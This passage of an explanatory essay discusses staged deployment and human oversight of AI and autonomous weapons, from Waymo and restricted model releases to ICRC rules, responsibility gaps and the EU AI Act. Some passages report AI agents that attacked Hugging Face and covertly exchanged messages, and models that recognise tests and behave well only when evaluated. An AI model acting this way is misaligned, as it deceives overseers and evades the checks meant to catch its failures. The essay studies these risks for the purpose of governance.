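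Each of those steps was irreversible, because anyone could download the model and keep it. Developers of the most capable American models now usually run them on computers they control, so they can withdraw access, much as Waymo can recall its cars. They can also widen access by type of user, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the two versions of its November 2026 model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

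The US government has taken a growing part in these decisions. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June, after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the result seems to be a de facto licensing system, as Lawfare calls it.

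| Step | Main evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| New version of Waymo's software | The company's tests against its own criteria | Waymo |
| Return to California's freeways | Proof that cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles | DMV |
| Larger versions of GPT-2 | Signs of misuse and the credibility of the text | OpenAI |
| Access to Mythos 5.2 | The applicant's field of work | Anthropic |
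| Release after early government access | Not public | The company, under government pressure |

For AI models, the evidence is weaker and it is less clear who has the authority to decide. Driving can be measured in miles, but language model use has no accepted equivalent, and the number of harmful replies depends on what people ask. Police and hospitals can notice injuries that Waymo misses, whereas misuse of a model often happens where the developer cannot see it. Restricting Mythos to certain organisations also tests something different from restricting a car to certain streets. If trusted users do no harm with a model, that is little evidence of what malicious users would do with it.

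In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that different parties hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, with no structure connecting them. Outsiders can usually ask, warn or publish, but not stop anything. The Commerce Department's action in June is an exception, though it relied on a power over exports. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to name the person responsible for each decision, give a date and a number that others can measure, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. They write that an untested stop authority "is a claim, not a fact". The DMV's authority met this last requirement in November.

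### When early steps are a poor guide

Waymo's early steps were informative because a single car can harm only the people near it, others can see most of its mistakes, and Waymo can take it off the road. Later driving also resembled earlier driving closely enough, at least on city streets, for the earlier record to help predict it. If one of these conditions fails, a successful step may be weak evidence that the next one is safe.

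Suppose a model fails in a particular way once in a million uses. Its developer allows 1,000 uses, then 10,000, then 100,000, and looks for problems each time. The chance of seeing no failures in all 111,000 uses is about 89%. If the developer then allows ten million uses, it should expect ten failures. If each failure breaks a customer's website, the developer can repair the sites and correct the model, but if each could start an epidemic, correcting the model after the first failure may be too late. Expanding more slowly helps only if the extra time produces other evidence, such as an audit or a test that deliberately provokes the failure.

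A system may also behave differently once it has more freedom. A teenager who spends sensibly with a £50 prepaid card may not do so with a parent's bank account. Waymo's cars drove differently on freeways because the surroundings were different, not to earn a wider permit. If a language model recognises that it is being evaluated, its good behaviour in a limited release could be much less informative. Even without this awareness, new opportunities can change a model's behaviour, as they did when the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to exchange messages.

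Most of those agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released to anyone. A gradual public release cannot limit what a model does inside the company beforehand, when it may already be writing code and running experiments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed legal requirements for this stage, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer lets a much stronger model help build the next one. He also proposed letting the government block risky training.

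The usefulness of such a wait would depend on what people do during it. Waymo took about two months from the wide release of its faulty school-bus software to finish the repair, with its cars on public streets every day and police officers issuing citations. Sixty to ninety days might therefore be enough to find a fault that occurs often and in plain view. It is probably too short to find a subtle error in AI-written research, since human auditors have so far recognised such errors little better than chance. The model would also need to meet a standard before the developer proceeds. Otherwise, every model could go ahead after 90 days, even if important questions were still open.

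### Learning by asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, examines mathematically how a system could learn when some mistakes are permanent. Most learning methods with proven guarantees depend on trying every kind of behaviour, which is acceptable only if the learner can recover from its mistakes.

In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, the learner faces a series of situations. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's overall chance is the product of these chances. A learner with a 99.9% chance in each of 500 situations has an overall chance of 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. It can ask a mentor what to do, but the aim is for it to need the mentor less and less.

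Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that this aim is out of reach without further assumptions, because any learner must either keep asking a mentor about a fixed share of situations or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then assume that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to be learned in settings where mistakes are harmless. Under these assumptions, their algorithm asks about a share of situations that shrinks towards zero, while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. It acts alone only when the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. A sequel with Juan Liévano-Karim, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the approach to settings where each action affects which situations the learner meets next.

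This gives incremental deployment a more precise rule than increasing the number of uses on a schedule. Operators grant the system independence in one kind of situation at a time, based on its record in that kind of situation, so a long safe record on city streets does not justify independence in freeway construction zones. Waymo's cars already do something similar when they contact a human agent about an unusual scene, and the June update made those agents better able to help a car that had entered a freeway construction zone.

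The rule depends on the system detecting that a situation is unfamiliar. A car that does not recognise a construction zone will not request help with it. The rule also requires a mentor who knows the safe answer and can give it in time. A person can tell a car to stay out of a closed lane, but nobody yet has experience of supervising research by a model much stronger than today's, so for some questions there may be no such mentor.

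## Proposed rules against unpredictable autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, recommended that states ban any such weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC would make unpredictability itself a reason to forbid a weapon, whereas taxi companies and AI developers accept some unpredictability and look for safeguards that work despite it.

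It also recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits on what they may attack, where and for how long, and only if people could supervise them and switch them off in time. The definition does not mention AI, and it covers a landmine, which explodes when somebody steps on it, as well as a drone that searches for tanks.

### The argument from the law of war

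The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, which are those that users cannot aim at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that this ban covers any autonomous weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain, because using it would amount to "blind firing". The concern is greatest for weapons that keep learning after launch.

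An autonomous weapon carries a target profile, such as a type of radar signal or the shape and speed of a type of vehicle, and strikes when its sensors find a match, so its user does not choose the specific target. The ICRC therefore holds that an attack begins when the commander activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a person is certain to judge whether the attack is lawful. The commander has to assess every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.

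This requirement is heavy, but it does not involve predicting which action will be taken. A commander who has established that all five possible strikes would be lawful does not need to know which one will happen. Yudkowsky's proposal for approving a smarter successor similarly covers every possible action in one statement.

Some targets make the legal assessment nearly impossible because their status can change in the minutes between activation and strike. The law protects a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a school is a military target only while an army is using it. The ICRC doubts that a general target profile can detect such changes, so it would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships.

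Most current practice already comes close to the proposed rules. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always under the watch of a person who can intervene. Landmines are the exception. The ICRC worries that armies are now adding AI to targeting, developing swarms and widening the range of targets.

Its argument about swarms seems too quick. It says that people could predict a complex swarm's behaviour only as a set of probabilities, and concludes that a swarm based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate. But gunners also rely on probabilities to forecast where their shells will land. A better reason for concern is that the gunners' forecast comes from many firings in similar conditions, whereas an enemy will try to put a swarm in conditions its makers never tested, much as KataGo's attackers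 did.

### Performance and effects

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predicting how a system will perform its task from predicting the effects of using it in a particular place.

A weapon can perform predictably and still have unpredictable effects. If a landmine explodes 99 times out of 100 when something heavier than 10 kg presses on it, its performance is highly predictable, but nobody can say whether it will kill a soldier next week or a farmer in ten years' time. A rule based only on performance would allow this mine. Conversely, it may be hard to predict the order in which a ship's automatic gun will shoot at incoming missiles, but if the sea around the ship is empty, the effects are fairly easy to predict.

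The ICRC's 2021 position concerned a weapon's effects, so it might have allowed the gun even if a neural network controlled it and nobody could explain the network's choices. The 2026 paper also covers whether people can understand and predict how the weapon works, and it seems to rule out a gun like this. That would be hard to justify if the gun could physically fire only over empty water. Neither document specifies how much prediction is enough. Holland Michel asks what level is appropriate for a given use and how anyone could assure it, and governments have not agreed on an answer.

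A weapon that performs well in tests may still fail on the battlefield. Holland Michel (2021) explains in *Known Unknowns* that problems with data make some failures of military systems "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". An army can know that such failures will occur without knowing when they will occur or what the weapon will hit.

### Limits on target, area and time

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy radar with a flying munition that circles until it detects a target. The munition searches a circle with a radius of 2 km, and vehicles in the region travel at up to 30 km/h. In a search lasting *t* hours, any vehicle within 2 + 30*t* km of the centre could enter the circle, so the commander needs to know what is within that distance, an area of π(2 + 30*t*)² square kilometres.

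| Length of search | Furthest starting point of a vehicle that could enter | Area to check |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 182 km | 104,000 km² |
| 1 hour | 32 km | 3,200 km² |
| 10 minutes | 7 km | 154 km² |

The area in the top row is about the size of Iceland, and no commander could know what every vehicle in it was doing.

A limit on the type of target narrows the possibilities further. Suppose the munition may attack only sources of radar signals, and reconnaissance finds three within 7 km. Two are military radars on lorries, and the third is a weather radar fixed to a hill 6 km from the centre, so it cannot enter the circle. If the munition works properly, it will hit one of the lorries or nothing. The commander cannot predict which lorry it will hit, or where on the road, but can check whether a strike on either would be lawful anywhere in the circle. If the road passes a school, the commander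 should move the circle or call off the attack.

The munition might also mistake a civilian vehicle for a radar. Suppose it does this with one in 1,000, and 100 drive through the circle every ten minutes. A six-hour search would produce 3.6 false detections on average. A ten-minute search would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one. That risk is much lower but surely still too high, so the commander would need to close the road or find a more reliable munition.

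The ICRC warns that opponents can hack or deceive autonomous weapons. False navigation signals, for example, could lead a munition out of its permitted area, where the commander's checks would no longer apply. The munition therefore needs a fallback that does not depend on those signals, such as a timer that disables the warhead.

### Testing and human judgment in American policy

The United States has no general ban on unpredictable weapons. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires realistic testing and, for some kinds of weapon, a review by senior officials. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person need not approve every strike. A commander may exercise this judgment when deciding whether to launch the weapon, which is also the moment the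 ICRC considers decisive.

The case for this approach is that weapons and their uses vary too much for one rule. A test can establish whether a particular system is reliable enough for a particular job, and a general ban might forbid a weapon that would hit fewer civilians than the one it replaced. This argument depends on the tests being good enough. Kuntz (2025) argues that the department needs AI for deterrence and fighting but lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust the algorithms will be in war, and does not appear to be developing those tools.

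That criticism also applies to the proposed ban, because nobody could show that a weapon was predictable without the same tools. But under the ICRC rule, an army could not use a weapon until somebody could predict its effects sufficiently well, while the American approach lets officials decide how much uncertainty to accept. During a war, they may be under pressure to accept a lot.

### The Geneva decision

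Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules.

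ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on rules for autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The UN talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November, after delegates had spent hours that night arguing over a handful of words. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had earlier forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

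The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It has argued that timing matters, because states banned blinding laser weapons before armies had widely used them, but restricted and then banned anti-personnel mines only after the mines had done great harm.

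Some observers and former officers want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. States negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines this way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise attract the countries least likely to build them, although it could still give others a standard to cite.

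### Responsibility for what nobody predicted

Suppose a drone whose software has learned to recognise missile launchers mistakes an ambulance for one and destroys it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn may create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does. People normally blame an operator for a machine's actions because the operator could have predicted and controlled them. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have done so, blaming either would be unjust.

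Matthias's argument is strongest if "predict" means predicting the particular act. But drunk drivers cannot predict whom they will hit, and people still blame them because they knew that driving drunk was dangerous. A commander who launches a munition that mistakes one vehicle in 1,000 for a radar is in a similar position. Matthias could reply that this makes the commander responsible for taking a risk, not for the death itself, and the law often makes a similar distinction between dangerous driving and murder. The gap in responsibility is then smaller than he suggested, but it remains for harms that nobody could foresee even in general terms.

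Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven replied in 2018 with an account of meaningful human control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates its two conditions. The system must track human reasons, meaning that it would behave differently if the relevant people had different reasons. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person who designed or operates it, understands what it can do, and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

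A landmine fails to track reasons because it will still explode after a peace treaty has removed the army's reason for laying it, such as stopping an enemy advance. Tracing is less of a problem, since the soldiers who laid the mine may have understood it perfectly. A drone could track reasons but fail at tracing if it reliably spared civilians but nobody understood how it recognised them.

Neither condition requires anyone to predict each strike, which answers part of Matthias's argument. But if nobody understands the system at all, then nobody has proper control of it under this account, as Matthias argues. The practical conclusion in that case is to build or choose a different system.

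Matthias's problem also makes tracking hard to verify. Somebody has to test a drone to show that it would have held its fire if an ambulance had been parked beside the target, and the next situation may differ from the test. A system that recognised tests could appear to track reasons that it would ignore in use. The account also does not specify whose reasons count. A commander may want a quick victory while the law requires caution, and a weapon that tracked the commander's wishes too closely could carry out attacks that amount to war crimes.

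Baum and colleagues focus on what people do before and after the system acts. Their main example is an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dealing with dozens of items an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and periodically reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse. The leader therefore writes down rules, values and conditions under which the agent must ask for help. For example, the rules might forbid the agent to share unpublished results and require it to ask before replying to a journalist. Afterwards, the leader reads the records and improves the rules. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight and intend it to supplement intervention during use.

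If the agent still leaks a manuscript, the leader has to answer for it, even without being at fault. Baum and colleagues base this duty on the leader's earlier opportunity to take precautions. Answering for the leak means giving reasons to the people affected, which doesn't imply deserving blame. This meets Matthias's complaint about fairness quite well, but it leaves some of his responsibility gap open. The families of the people in the ambulance would be owed an explanation, but perhaps nobody would deserve punishment.

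Reviewing records afterwards and correcting the rules works better for correspondence than for weapons. A research leader can apologise for a bad email, but a commander cannot undo the deaths a strike causes. With weapons, more therefore depends on the rules written in advance. The ICRC points out that judgments such as whether somebody is a combatant cannot be fully reduced to a formula. Limits on where and for how long a weapon operates are easier to write down, and they make it less likely that such a judgment will be needed.

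The chance to take precautions also does little for someone who cannot tell what to guard against. If an army gives a commander a weapon whose effects nobody can predict, writing rules for it may be a formality, and holding the commander responsible for the result looks like finding a scapegoat. Baum and colleagues therefore need something like the tracing condition. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would also help, because it would ensure that whoever is held responsible could have known roughly what might happen.

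### Article 14 and the people it relies on

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. It does not require the system to be predictable. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay in June 2026, and Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They note that many AI agents will not count as high-risk. An agent counts if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A general office assistant could meet neither condition.

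Where Article 14 does apply, it depends on overseers noticing mistakes, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which people failed to detect an AI system's errors, and others in which overseers introduced new errors and biases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on why oversight fails in these ways. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. Users who must approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading closely. Experienced programmers overseeing coding agents often assume that the agent will follow its plan and that code which passes its tests is correct.

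Article 14 expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to overcome it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. She called this deeper difficulty an irony of automation. Operators can also stop paying attention, and in an extreme case in 2018, a Waymo safety driver fell asleep.

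Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight can make later systems worse. If users approve actions without reading them, and developers train the next model on those approvals, the training will reward whatever tired people let through. They suggest rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and making the software pause at important decisions. These ideas are sensible, but the paper includes no experiment showing how many more errors people would catch. Its evidence of lost attention is also more convincing than its evidence of lasting damage to people's skills, which comes partly from studies of essay writing.

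Supervision is harder still when a weapon has to act quickly. Suppose that 20 drones approach a ship and will reach it in 30 seconds. A person supervising the ship's automatic gun would have at most 1.5 seconds to judge each target. The supervisor could stop the gun, but could hardly check whether one of the 20 targets was a civilian aircraft. The captain would have had far more time to find out whether civilian aircraft were nearby before switching the gun to automatic.
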